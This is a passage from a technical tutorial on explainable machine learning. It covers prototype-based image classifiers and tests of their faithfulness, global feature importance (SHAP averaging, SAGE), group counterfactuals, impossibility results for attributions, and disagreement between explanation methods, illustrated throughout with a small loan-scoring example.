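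At this stage a prototype is a list of numbers that may not match anything in a photograph. Chen and colleagues therefore replace each one with the network's nearest representation of a patch from a training image of the same species. This step, called projection, ties every prototype to a real image that the model can display. An earlier design needed a separate decoder to draw its prototypes, and the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures from natural photographs. Projection can lower the correct species' score, but Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the drop, provided that the prototypes move only a little and some other conditions hold.

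In the final stage, training adjusts only the last layer's weights. This optimization problem is convex, like fitting the loan formula. Developers can then repeat the whole cycle.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a co-inventor of ProtoPNet, made the general argument for such models in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

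Rudin also disputes that accuracy requires opaque models. For example, a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The Rashomon effect also supports her view, because when many models predict equally well, one of them may be simple enough to understand.

The first argument is strongest against explanations that approximate the model, such as LIME's, and weaker against counterfactuals, because anyone with query access can check them on the model itself. The second argument fits tabular data, where the features already mean something to people. The fitted loan formula meets Rudin's standard without using prototypes.

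Images are harder because individual pixels have no meaning, and a large network has to process them before the model can compare the image with prototypes. *This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are true by design, but researchers can establish the third only by testing it.

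### PIP-Net and the later designs

ProtoPNet assigns each prototype to one species, although many birds share features such as a white wing bar. ProtoPool, a 2022 successor, lets classes share prototypes and needs about 200 for the bird dataset instead of 2,000.

PIP-Net (2023) does not store a list of numbers for each prototype. Its network outputs one similarity map per prototype, and a softmax at each grid position encourages each patch to belong to only one prototype. During training, the network receives two altered versions of each image, and the loss is lower when it assigns matching patches to the same prototype. All weights in the last layer are positive or zero, so a prototype can raise a class's score but cannot lower it. PIP-Net has no projection step, so the patches it displays are the closest matches to a prototype, not the prototype itself.

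ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT use transformers instead of convolutional networks and compare prototypes with small neighbourhoods of patches. In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) leave an existing network unchanged and learn a "codebook" of prototypes for its patches. They describe these prototypes as grounded in the training data, but the link is looser than in ProtoPNet. Their loss pulls each prototype towards the average of its assigned patches, and this average need not match any single patch.

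Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, also start from a frozen network, but learn the prototypes without class labels. DisParQ has 1,024 prototypes, selects 16 for each image and assigns every location to exactly one of those 16. A separate code, called an attribute, records how the part looks, such as the type of wheel. A small transformer then combines the prototypes, locations and attributes into a description of the whole image, which a classifier uses to score the classes. Unlike in ProtoPNet, the class score is therefore not a simple sum of similarities. To find out how much a prototype mattered, Pardyl and colleagues remove it and rerun the rest of the model. This test is post hoc, even though the prototypes are built into the model.

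### What a prototype stands for

An explanation of the form "this looks like that" is useful only if the reader can tell what "that" refers to. A prototype that matches a beak in one photograph and a wing in the next has no clear meaning, even if both matches affect the prediction.

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, applied 22 measures to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. For the bird photographs, they drew a box around the area each prototype highlighted and recorded which labelled body parts fell inside it. Consistency was generally low for all three models, though slightly better for PIP-Net. A prototype that might appear to show one thing in a single photograph typically corresponded to several across the test set.

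For an average bird photograph, 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes had similarity scores above a tenth of the highest score, compared with 68 for PIP-Net. This count makes ProtoPNet look harder to read than it is, because it leaves out the weights in the last layer. Over 99% of those weights were zero, leaving about 14 prototypes per species, so someone checking the score for one species can ignore most of the matches.

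Schlinge and colleagues also tried ProtoPNet's pruning step, which is meant to remove prototypes that respond to the background. It removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1%. This drop is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence for their view that such prototypes still matter for classification. Their measures of background overlap hardly changed, which is better evidence that pruning failed.

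The choice of images affects these results. The original PIP-Net study reported a purity of 0.93, where purity measures how consistently a prototype's matches show the same labelled part. That measure uses only the ten closest training images, so it leaves out the weaker matches that Schlinge and colleagues included. Purity also depends on the grid. PIP-Net originally used 28 by 28 cells, and Janusz and colleagues measured a purity of only 0.34 with 7 by 7 cells and less retraining of the network. An auditor should look at a prototype's typical and weak matches as well as its best ones.

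Pardyl and colleagues showed each of 120 participants image patches for a prototype and then a new image with four marked regions. Participants had to pick the region where the model had located that prototype, or answer "none of the above". Each person did this 21 times, with prototypes from three methods and no indication of which method each came from.

| Images | DisParQ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
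| Birds | 65% | 64% |
| Cars | 73% | 64% |
| PartImageNet (varied objects) | 69% | 53% |
| All | 69% | 60% |

DisParQ's advantage was statistically significant overall, on cars and on PartImageNet, but not on birds. Random guessing would be right at most 25% of the time, so both methods' prototypes conveyed some information. Participants still chose wrongly in almost a third of cases with DisParQ. They also rated each prototype's consistency, and gave all the methods similarly low ratings on PartImageNet. The study shows that people can often predict where the model will find a prototype, which is different from using prototypes to notice the model's errors.

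### Whether the displayed patch is what the network compared

To show where it found a prototype, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7-by-7 similarity map to the size of the photograph. This assumes that each cell only contains information from the patch at the same position. Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProtoMask* that current convolutional networks are often so deep that one cell can draw on the entire image. Changing an area that the explanation doesn't highlight can therefore change the similarity.

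Janusz and colleagues measured this with an existing benchmark. The changes altered ProtoPNet's similarity scores by 23.7% and lowered its accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%. The transformer version of ProtoQuant was far more stable. Its similarity scores changed by 0.07% and its accuracy fell by 0.35 points. However, the highlighted location still shifted about as much as ProtoViT's, so a stable score doesn't guarantee that the picture shown to the user is right.

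Transformers make the problem worse because attention mixes information between patches. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested prototype models by passing each highlighted region through the network by itself. If the explanation were complete, the model should still be able to classify the image from those regions. The table gives their results on birds. All the models, including ProtoPNet, were built on transformers.

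| Model | Normal accuracy | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained | Evidence left after masking the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 84% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 84% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 83% |

The second column of figures probably exaggerates the problem, because the networks had never seen isolated regions in training. The third is fairer, since Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the last layers under the new conditions, but accuracy was still 29 to 67 percentage points below normal. The choice of regions also affects accuracy. ProtoViT's was 44.8% when the researchers replaced its regions with parts found by their own method.

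The last column comes from a simpler test, which replaced a region's pixels with the average colour and measured how much of its reported evidence remained. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence came from elsewhere in the image. ProtoViT's scores may instead be high whatever the image contains, since removing all the other regions changed its evidence by only 10%. Either way, the displayed patch did not account for the score, because 83% of the evidence remained without it.

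Auditors can run the masking test on any prototype model that accepts altered images. They should mask the highlighted patch and check that the similarity drops, then mask everything else and check that it stays about the same. (The loan model passes trivially, since it compares whole applications and uses nothing outside them.)

Some newer designs prevent the leak. ProtoMask cuts the image into segments and passes each through the network separately. Its accuracy on birds was 73.0% with one segmentation program and 60.1% with another, so the quality of the segments matters a great deal. ProtoPNet reached 68.6% under similar training. Tomczyk and colleagues' IsoPartFormer processes each part alone and allows information to pass only between pairs of parts, whose interactions appear as separate terms in the score. The reported contribution of a part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the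 actual effect of removing it, compared with 0.11 to 0.17 for the three models in the table.

### Similarity to the network and similarity to people

A person may not see the resemblance the model finds between an image patch and a prototype, even if the model compared exactly the patch it displays. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed this with two experiments on ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021).

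In one experiment, researchers took photographs of birds that the model classified correctly and chose a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as the head. They then searched for pixel changes of at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 that would raise the prototype's similarity elsewhere in the photograph and lower it at the original location. The altered photographs looked unchanged to a person. The model still named the right species, so checking only its predictions would not have revealed that it now matched a head prototype to a bird's stomach.

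Such changes don't arise by accident, so the other experiment is more relevant to ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files and left the rest unchanged. After training, they tested the model on photographs of the compressed species with and without compression. The two versions looked almost the same to a person, but without compression, similarity to the top prototype dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The model had learned to use compression as a clue to the species, but its explanations showed patches of bird and gave no sign of this.

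Something similar could happen in a hospital if most of the scans of sick patients came from one machine. An auditor can check for this by making changes that should not matter, such as recompressing the images, and comparing the similarity scores before and after. Schlinge and colleagues tested small changes in colour, noise, blur and compression. PIP-Net's prototypes were the most stable, as expected, because its training rewards assigning the same prototypes to two altered versions of an image.

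### The cost in accuracy

Chen and colleagues reported that ProtoPNet was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks with the same design. Janusz and colleagues give more recent figures for the bird dataset.

| Underlying network | Ordinary network | ProtoQuant | Other prototype models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 82.5% | ProtoPool 85.5%, PIP-Net 82.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 87.6% | PIP-Net 84.3% |
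| DeiT-Small | 86.9% | 86.9% | ProtoViT 85.4%, ProtoPFormer 84.9% |

On birds, prototype models lose up to about four points of accuracy compared with ordinary networks, though some lose nothing and ProtoPool did slightly better. The loss can be larger on other data. On photographs of dogs, PIP-Net scored 80.8% and the ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny 92.0%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of everyday images, ProtoQuant lost between 0.6 and 3 points, depending on the network. Preventing information from leaking between parts reduced IsoPartFormer's accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points on birds, aircraft and cars.

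DisParQ scored 83.2% on ImageNet, against 83.4% for the network it was built on, and lost at most 2.2 points on four more specialised datasets. Its list of parts is readable, but the classifier also relies heavily on attributes, and removing them lowered accuracy by 12.2 points. The attributes are hard to interpret because each consists of 16 codes with 64 possible values each, which is far too many combinations for a person to learn.

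Keeping explanations short can also reduce accuracy. ProtoQuant reached 87.8% on birds when each species could use the whole codebook, but only 67.2% when Janusz and colleagues limited each species to its ten most important prototypes. Further training with this limit raised accuracy to 86.1%. A developer who wants short explanations should therefore train the model with the limit in place, rather than display the top ten prototypes of a model that uses many more.

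## Moving from single predictions to the whole model

A prototype model uses the same stored examples for every input, but they don't fully explain the model because its predictions also depend on the similarity formula and the weights in the last layer. For example, the loan version predicts approval for borrower C, but it would predict refusal if the lender doubled the weights on B's similarity, even with the same two prototypes.

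With the other four methods, an analyst has to combine many individual explanations to describe the whole model, and each way of combining them loses some information.

### Averaging SHAP values

The table gives the SHAP values for the scores of the four borrowers, who also serve as the reference data. The last two columns show how much each feature reduces the squared error of the prediction for each borrower.

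| Borrower | SHAP, income | SHAP, debt | Error removed by income | Error removed by debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +2 | 12 | 12 |
| B | +2 | −2 | −4 | 4 |
| C | −2 | +2 | 4 | −4 |
| D | −2 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Average of absolute values | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Income and debt each help two borrowers and hurt two, so their signed averages are 0 even though the model uses both features. Whenever the features are independent and the explained cases are also the reference data, every feature's signed average is zero, whatever the model. Signed averages are more useful for subgroups. For the three borrowers the model refuses, each feature averages −0.67.

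Analysts therefore usually average the absolute values, which gives 2 for each feature. This hides direction, so the result would be the same if debt raised scores instead of lowering them. It also combines size and frequency, so a feature that moves every score by 2 has the same average as one that moves one score in a hundred by 200.

*Explainable AI for Trees* describes a model of mortality risk for 14,407 people in which some medical measurements had little importance on average but a very large effect on the predictions for a few people. A SHAP summary plot shows these rare large effects because it draws one dot per person for each feature.

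### SAGE

A feature can have a large effect on a model's predictions without making them more accurate. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) to measure how much each feature contributes to accuracy. It applies Shapley's formula to

v(S) = average loss of the mean prediction − average loss using only the features in S

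For the loan model, the average squared error is 9 when the lender predicts a score of 5 for everyone. It falls to 5 with income or debt alone and to 1 with both. Each feature lowers the error by 4 whether it is added first or second, so each has a SAGE value of 4. A feature's SAGE value is also the average of its SHAP values computed on each case's loss, as the table shows. This average hides the fact that income makes the prediction worse for borrower B. Income pushes B's predicted score up, but B's recorded score is below average.

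If a software fault reverses the sign of every debt in the lender's records, the mean absolute SHAP values both stay at 2, since debt still changes the predictions by as much as before. Debt's SAGE value drops from 4 to −12 because debt now makes the predictions much worse. Covert and colleagues introduced similar faults into a bank's marketing data, such as shifting every month by one, and the SAGE value of the affected feature changed visibly.

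SAGE needs recorded outcomes, which an outside auditor may not have. Its sampling algorithm used 100 to 10,000 times fewer model runs than averaging separate explanations of the loss. But a simpler method, shuffling one feature at a time and measuring the drop in accuracy, may be enough. Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of subsets of features and checked how closely each subset's summed importance scores tracked the model's performance. On the bank data, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for shuffling, and the two were just as close on the other four datasets.

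Neither kind of average is necessarily a good way to choose which features to drop. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples for Shapley scores, including global scores like SAGE.

### A zero average for a feature the model uses

Even a mean absolute SHAP value of exactly zero doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove this for marginal averaging, the version that mixes feature values from different cases. For example, a lender might have three records and a model that also scores the three combinations of income and debt missing from the data.

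| Income | Debt | In the data | Score | SHAP, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 10 | +3 |
| 2 | 0 | No | 5 | 0 |

The first two applicants have the same debt, but the model approves one and refuses the other, so income determines the outcome. For the first applicant, adding income first lowers the average score from 5 to 4, while adding it second raises the average from 5 to 6. These effects cancel only because the model gives a score of 0 to an income of 0 with a debt of 1, a combination that no applicant has.

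Shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values fixes this, because the average then also covers the missing combinations. In this example, income's mean absolute SHAP value becomes 0.67. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the analyst can discard a feature whose value is zero after shuffling.

For small values above zero, their guarantee is much weaker. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the mean absolute value is at most ε, some model without the feature has a mean squared difference from the original of less than d²ε, where d is the number of features. With 50 features, ε must be below 0.0001 for this bound to be tighter than 0.25, which always predicting 0.5 already guarantees. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say there are better ways to eliminate features.

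### Clusters of saliency maps

Averaging saliency maps works badly when the important object appears in different places. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, use ship photographs as an example. One map may highlight the sails and another the bow, but their average highlights the centre of the picture.

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) makes a layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) map for each image, links the maps by similarity and looks for clusters in the resulting network. For one classifier's "horse" images, it found four clusters. Maps in one highlighted a horse and rider, maps in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and maps in the other two highlighted a source tag in the corner of the photograph.

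The analyst still has to interpret the clusters and decide how many to look for, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls a critical decision. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) summarises each cluster by its average map, which is reasonable if the scans are aligned but brings back the ship problem if they aren't. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that inspecting individual maps cannot establish that a model consistently avoids such shortcuts. Clustering covers far more cases than a person could inspect, but it cannot establish this either for kinds of image missing from the dataset.

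### Counterfactuals for groups

The loan model refuses borrowers B, C and D. If they can change only their debt, B and C need to cut it by 0.5 and D by 2.5. A single rule for all three must therefore either leave D refused or require B and C to cut their debt by five times as much as necessary.

AReS, from *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020), produces separate if-then rules for subgroups, such as applicants with low incomes, and balances correctness, readability and how hard the recommended changes are to make. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) gives the whole group one direction of change, such as cutting debt, and calculates how far each person has to go. This covers everyone, and no one has to go further in that direction than they need to. *GLANCE* (2024) points out that AReS may not cover everyone, and that turning GLOBE-CE's output into fixed actions could produce as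 many actions as there are people.

Incomplete coverage can hide unequal treatment. B, the refused borrower with a high income, has to cut debt by 0.5, while C and D, the two with low incomes, have to cut it by 1.5 on average. A summary that covered C but not D would give 0.5 for both income groups. Ley and colleagues add that a method can create an apparent bias where none exists if it finds larger changes than necessary for one group. An auditor should therefore report coverage alongside the average size of the required change.

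### Adding up influence

The sum of the influence estimates for several training examples can differ greatly from the effect of deleting the whole group. Suppose the lender had entered B's record twice by mistake. The new applicant would then score 3.64. Deleting either copy would raise the score by only 0.36, because the other copy still lowers it, but deleting both would raise it by 2.86. Even exact leave-one-out effects would therefore add up to only 0.72, about a quarter of the group's effect.

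Opposite effects can also cancel. The four influence estimates for the applicant's score, −0.125, +0.625, −0.125 and −0.375, add up to zero. Influence estimates over the entire training set always do so when the model is at its minimum loss, because the gradients of the examples' losses add up to zero there.

### What one explanation reveals about other inputs

People often take an explanation of one prediction as evidence of how the model treats similar cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask when this is justified in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (August 2025, revised November 2026).

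The framework starts with the set of all models that the auditor considers possible, such as all linear formulas. The prediction rules out every model that gives this applicant a different score, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if it reduces the number of output combinations that the remaining models can produce on a random sample of other inputs.

If the auditor knows that the loan model is linear, the score of 4 and the gradient of (2, −2) determine the entire formula. If the auditor knows only that the model is differentiable, meaning that it has a slope at every point, the gradient is uninformative. To see why, hold debt at 1, so that the loan formula becomes 3 + 2 × income. Now compare it with a second model, where u is the difference between a person's income and the applicant's income of 0.5:

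score = 4 + 2u × (1 − (u/w)²)² if u is between −w and w, and 4 otherwise

Both models give the applicant a score of 4 and have a slope of 2 at her income. But with w = 0.01, the second gives exactly 4 to everyone whose income differs from hers by more than 0.01. If the auditor's nearest test case is closer than that, a smaller w will keep its score at 4. The same kind of narrow wiggle can give any differentiable model the required slope at 0.5 without changing its scores on the test cases. The gradient therefore doesn't rule out any combination of scores on those cases.

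A limit on the slope doesn't help, because the slope of this wiggle stays between −1.6 and 2 however narrow it is. The curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, grows as the wiggle narrows and reaches 1,600 when w is 0.01. If the auditor knows that the curvature never exceeds 1, the score at an income of 0.6 must lie between 4.195 and 4.205. At an income of 1.5, the range is 5.5 to 6.5, so the applicant still can't tell from the gradient alone whether that income would get her the loan.

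SHAP values depend on outputs farther away, but they have a similar weakness. With marginal averaging, they depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put a tiny leaf around each test case and give it any output without changing the applicant's SHAP values. A tree with at most K levels of splits has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so it can't do this once there are enough test cases. The proof assumes continuous features, so that a random test case almost never has exactly the applicant's income. It doesn't carry over directly to yes-or-no features, whose values many applicants share.

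A counterfactual would be true even if the lender's model approved the suggested application and refused all others. If the lender reports that the suggested application scores 7, and the score changes by at most 3 per unit of distance, every application within a third of a unit of it must score at least 6.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | What makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable models, even with limited slope | Limits on slope and curvature |
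| SHAP, marginal | Trees of any depth | A limit on depth |
| Counterfactual, perhaps not the nearest | Trees of any depth, differentiable models | A limit on tree depth, or a limit on slope plus the counterfactual's score |
| Counterfactual, guaranteed nearest | None of these | No further knowledge |

A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest is informative because it rules out approval anywhere closer. The applicant's nearest counterfactual is 0.71 away, so the lender would refuse every application less than 0.71 from hers. Integer programming and logic solvers can provide this guarantee for some models, including trees, so Günther and colleagues are too sweeping when they say that practical methods never provide it.

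No finite number of explanations is informative for the unrestricted models in the table, which also affects the averages discussed above. However, this framework excludes a model only if it is incompatible with the explanations. An auditor who tests 1,000 random applicants can still draw statistical conclusions about the population, and Günther and colleagues leave such arguments to future work.

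### When attributions are no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask the more practical question of whether a user can tell from a feature's attribution if raising that feature would raise the output. They study methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference average. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function.

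Suppose two lenders use only income, and their reference cases have incomes of −1 and 1.

| Model | Score at −1 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 1 | SHAP at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2 × income | 1 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| 5 − 2 × (income without its sign) | 3 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

Both models average 3 over the reference cases, so by completeness the attribution at 0.5 must be 4 − 3 = +1 for both, even though a small pay rise helps the applicant under the first model and hurts her under the second.

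The theorem extends this to any feature of any case under two assumptions. The reference data must include values outside the range of changes that interests the user, and the possible models must include ones that combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't. When both assumptions hold, no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing, and this includes rules for detecting whether the model reacts to a feature at all.

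This result describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method performed close to random guessing, although the tests changed only one pixel at a time.

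They also state that the gradient always shows whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. As printed, the proposition fixes the size of the change before the model is chosen, so the narrow wiggle above is a counterexample. The claim holds for one model at a time, or for models with limited curvature, which agrees with Günther and colleagues' result.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. For ten features and a model with limited slope, about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in output with over 90% reliability and no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, but checking one proposed change takes a single query.

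### Why debugging needs less than a guarantee

A developer looking for a fault can use an explanation as a lead and then check it by other means. Günther and colleagues accept this use, along with exploratory data analysis. *Explainable AI for Trees* tracked each feature's share of the loss in a simulated deployment of a hospital model that predicts how long procedures take. A spike in the share for general anaesthesia led to the discovery of a temporary fault in the electronic records that had gone unnoticed. The fault could be checked in the records, so finding it didn't require a theorem about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

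A false lead wastes some of a developer's time, but an applicant who mistakes a positive SHAP value for advice could spend years raising her income for nothing.

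## Choosing a method and handling disagreement

A developer looking for a fault in the model and an applicant looking for advice need different explanations of the same loan refusal. The table compares the five methods' outputs for the loan applicant.

| Method | Question it answers | Output for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Why is her score below the average borrower's? | Income +1, debt −2 |
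| Saliency map (gradient) | How fast would her score move if a feature changed slightly? | Income +2, debt −2 |
| Counterfactual explanation | What is the smallest change that would win approval? | Income 1 and debt 0.5, instead of 0.5 and 1 |
| Influence function | How would her score change without a given borrower's record? | A −0.125, B +0.625, C −0.125, D −0.375 |
| Prototype model | Which stored case does she resemble most? | Similarity of 1.61 to B and 0.21 to A |

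These outputs are consistent, though some look contradictory. Income has a positive SHAP value because hers is already above the borrowers' average, and the counterfactual has her income rising because a further increase would still help. Debt's SHAP value is twice the size of income's, even though their gradients are the same size, because her debt is a full unit above average and her income only half a unit. Multiplying the gradient by the changes in the counterfactual (+0.5 and −0.5) gives the two points she is missing.

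Borrower B is both the nearest prototype and the most influential training example, but the most similar example isn't always the most influential. B is the nearest prototype because B's income and debt are close to the applicant's, while B's influence also depends on B's residual. If the recorded scores had fitted the formula exactly, deleting B would have left the applicant's score at 4, but her similarity to B would still be 1.61. The similarity and the influence also come from different models.

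*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates reasons for a decision, such as "her annual income is $20K", from counterfactuals, which answer "why not?" Even one question can have several good answers. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no single best way to generate counterfactuals and favours running several generators, so people can make their own trade-offs among the results.

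### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down the question, including whether it concerns the score or the decision, and one case or many. The table above then usually leaves one family.
2. Check what access the owner allows. If the question is about training data and the owner won't share it, the auditor should report the question as unanswered. A SHAP value is no substitute.
3. Match the method to the data. For tables, Sarpong and Commey suggest TreeSHAP with marginal averaging as the default for tree models. For images, they prefer a blurred or average baseline to a black one. For text, they warn that scores for single words miss meaning that comes from combinations.
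4. Estimate the cost, including the cost of checking the result.
5. Decide how to present the result to the reader, and go back to the first step if the reader can't use it.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) starts with who the explanation is for, then turns to what to explain. That order is better when no one has yet decided what to explain. The paper also suggests that people subject to a decision tend to find examples and counterfactuals more intuitive than other explanations.

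The next table gives typical costs for one explanation.

| Method | Model queries | Gradients | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all groups of 10 features, 100 reference cases | 102,400 | 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 groups, 100 reference cases | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| TreeSHAP | 0 (works on the trees directly) | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, Grad-CAM, LRP | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0 | About 50 | 0 |
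| Integrated gradients | 0 | 20 to 300 | 0 |
| Counterfactual, search by queries | 1 per candidate | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual, search by gradients | 1 to check the result | 1 per step and starting point | 0 |
| Influence function | 0 | 1 per training example, plus the Hessian calculation | 0 |
| Leave-one-out check | 1 per trained model | 0 | 1 per deletion and random seed |
| Prototype model | 1 | 0 | 1, to build the model |

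These numbers add up over a whole dataset. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to run KernelSHAP on 9,000 credit cases with the settings in the first row, or roughly ten seconds per case. Running it five times to measure its variability takes about five days.

### How practitioners handled disagreement in 2022

Many analysts run several methods on the same prediction and get different results. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the 25, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. They worried when the top features differed, when the features were ranked in a different order, or when the same feature had opposite signs. Almost none compared the raw numbers, because 24 thought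 the methods' values were on different scales.

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tabular data, text and images. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. One would expect this, since the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution. Estimation error can explain little of the disagreement, because the researchers raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing, and on the COMPAS data KernelSHAP covered all 128 subsets of the seven features.

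Agreement between methods also depended on whether they explained image regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on regions, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on single pixels was 0.001.

In a separate study, 25 participants saw pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and said which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases involving it and gradient times input in 7%. A third of their reasons were that one method was inherently better, for example because its paper was newer or its theory stronger. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor criterion for an audit, because the most important faults to find are unexpected.

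The study's best-known figure is that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements. It comes from only 14 people, so it is weak evidence about practitioners in general. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

### A benchmark with known answers

Researchers who know the correct attributions can score methods against them instead of only comparing the methods with each other. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, created three artificial datasets with 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label. The known formulas that generate the labels also give the correct attributions. The table gives each method's average rank correlation with those attributions.

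| Task | AGOP-IxG | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Nonlinear, few features | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Interactions | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, filters the gradient to keep directions that matter across the training data. It did best on seven of the nine combinations of task and measure. LIME found more of the truly important features on the linear task, and SHAP was ahead by 0.001 on the nonlinear one. On two real datasets, Katakam used the ROAR retraining benchmark instead. Integrated gradients did best on the first dataset, where AGOP-IxG came last, and LIME did best on the second. The differences were at most 0.01 on a score of about 0.4.

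The choice of correct answer favours some methods. For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam defined the correct answer as gradient times input, applied to the true formula. Suppose that formula is x₀x₁ + x₂, and all three features equal 1 in one example but average zero across the data. Gradient times input then gives each feature a third of the total. Exact SHAP values give a quarter each to x₀ and x₁ and half to x₂, so even a perfect SHAP calculation would not get full marks.

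The benchmark's correct answers also describe how Katakam generated the labels, which may differ from what the networks learned. The networks fitted their training data perfectly, including the random noise in the labels, so they may use some of the irrelevant features. If they do, a faithful explanation would have to give those features some credit. The benchmark is better evidence about speed. For about 1,000 cases, SHAP took 33 seconds, integrated gradients took 2 seconds and AGOP-IxG took at most 0.1 seconds.

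### Agreement among training-data attribution methods

Methods that score training examples disagree even more. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 of them on 35 fine-tuned language models, covering seven base models and five tasks. The methods fall into four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, a separate text-embedding model, or shared words.

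For each output, the researchers drew 2,000 random pairs of training documents and tested how often one method's scores predicted which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The only pairs of methods that consistently reached 75% came from the same family, but some same-family pairs did much worse. Two gradient methods, for example, reached just 56% on general instruction data. Across families, only the word-based and embedding methods predicted each other's rankings with more than 65% accuracy. Rank correlations between families were low, and those between gradient and embedding methods were negligible.

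Schoenegger and Roth also found pairs of methods, such as plain gradients and gradients adjusted by the Hessian, with high predictability but an average rank correlation near zero. This probably means that the two methods agree on some outputs and rank documents in roughly opposite orders on others. The predictability test would not detect the reversal, because it fits a separate coefficient for each output and the coefficient can be negative, so a method that ranked every document in reverse order would score 100%. Schoenegger and Roth conclude instead that such methods agree on the relative importance of documents but not on the full ranking. That is doubtful, because Kendall's correlation, one of their measures of full agreement, is the share of document pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

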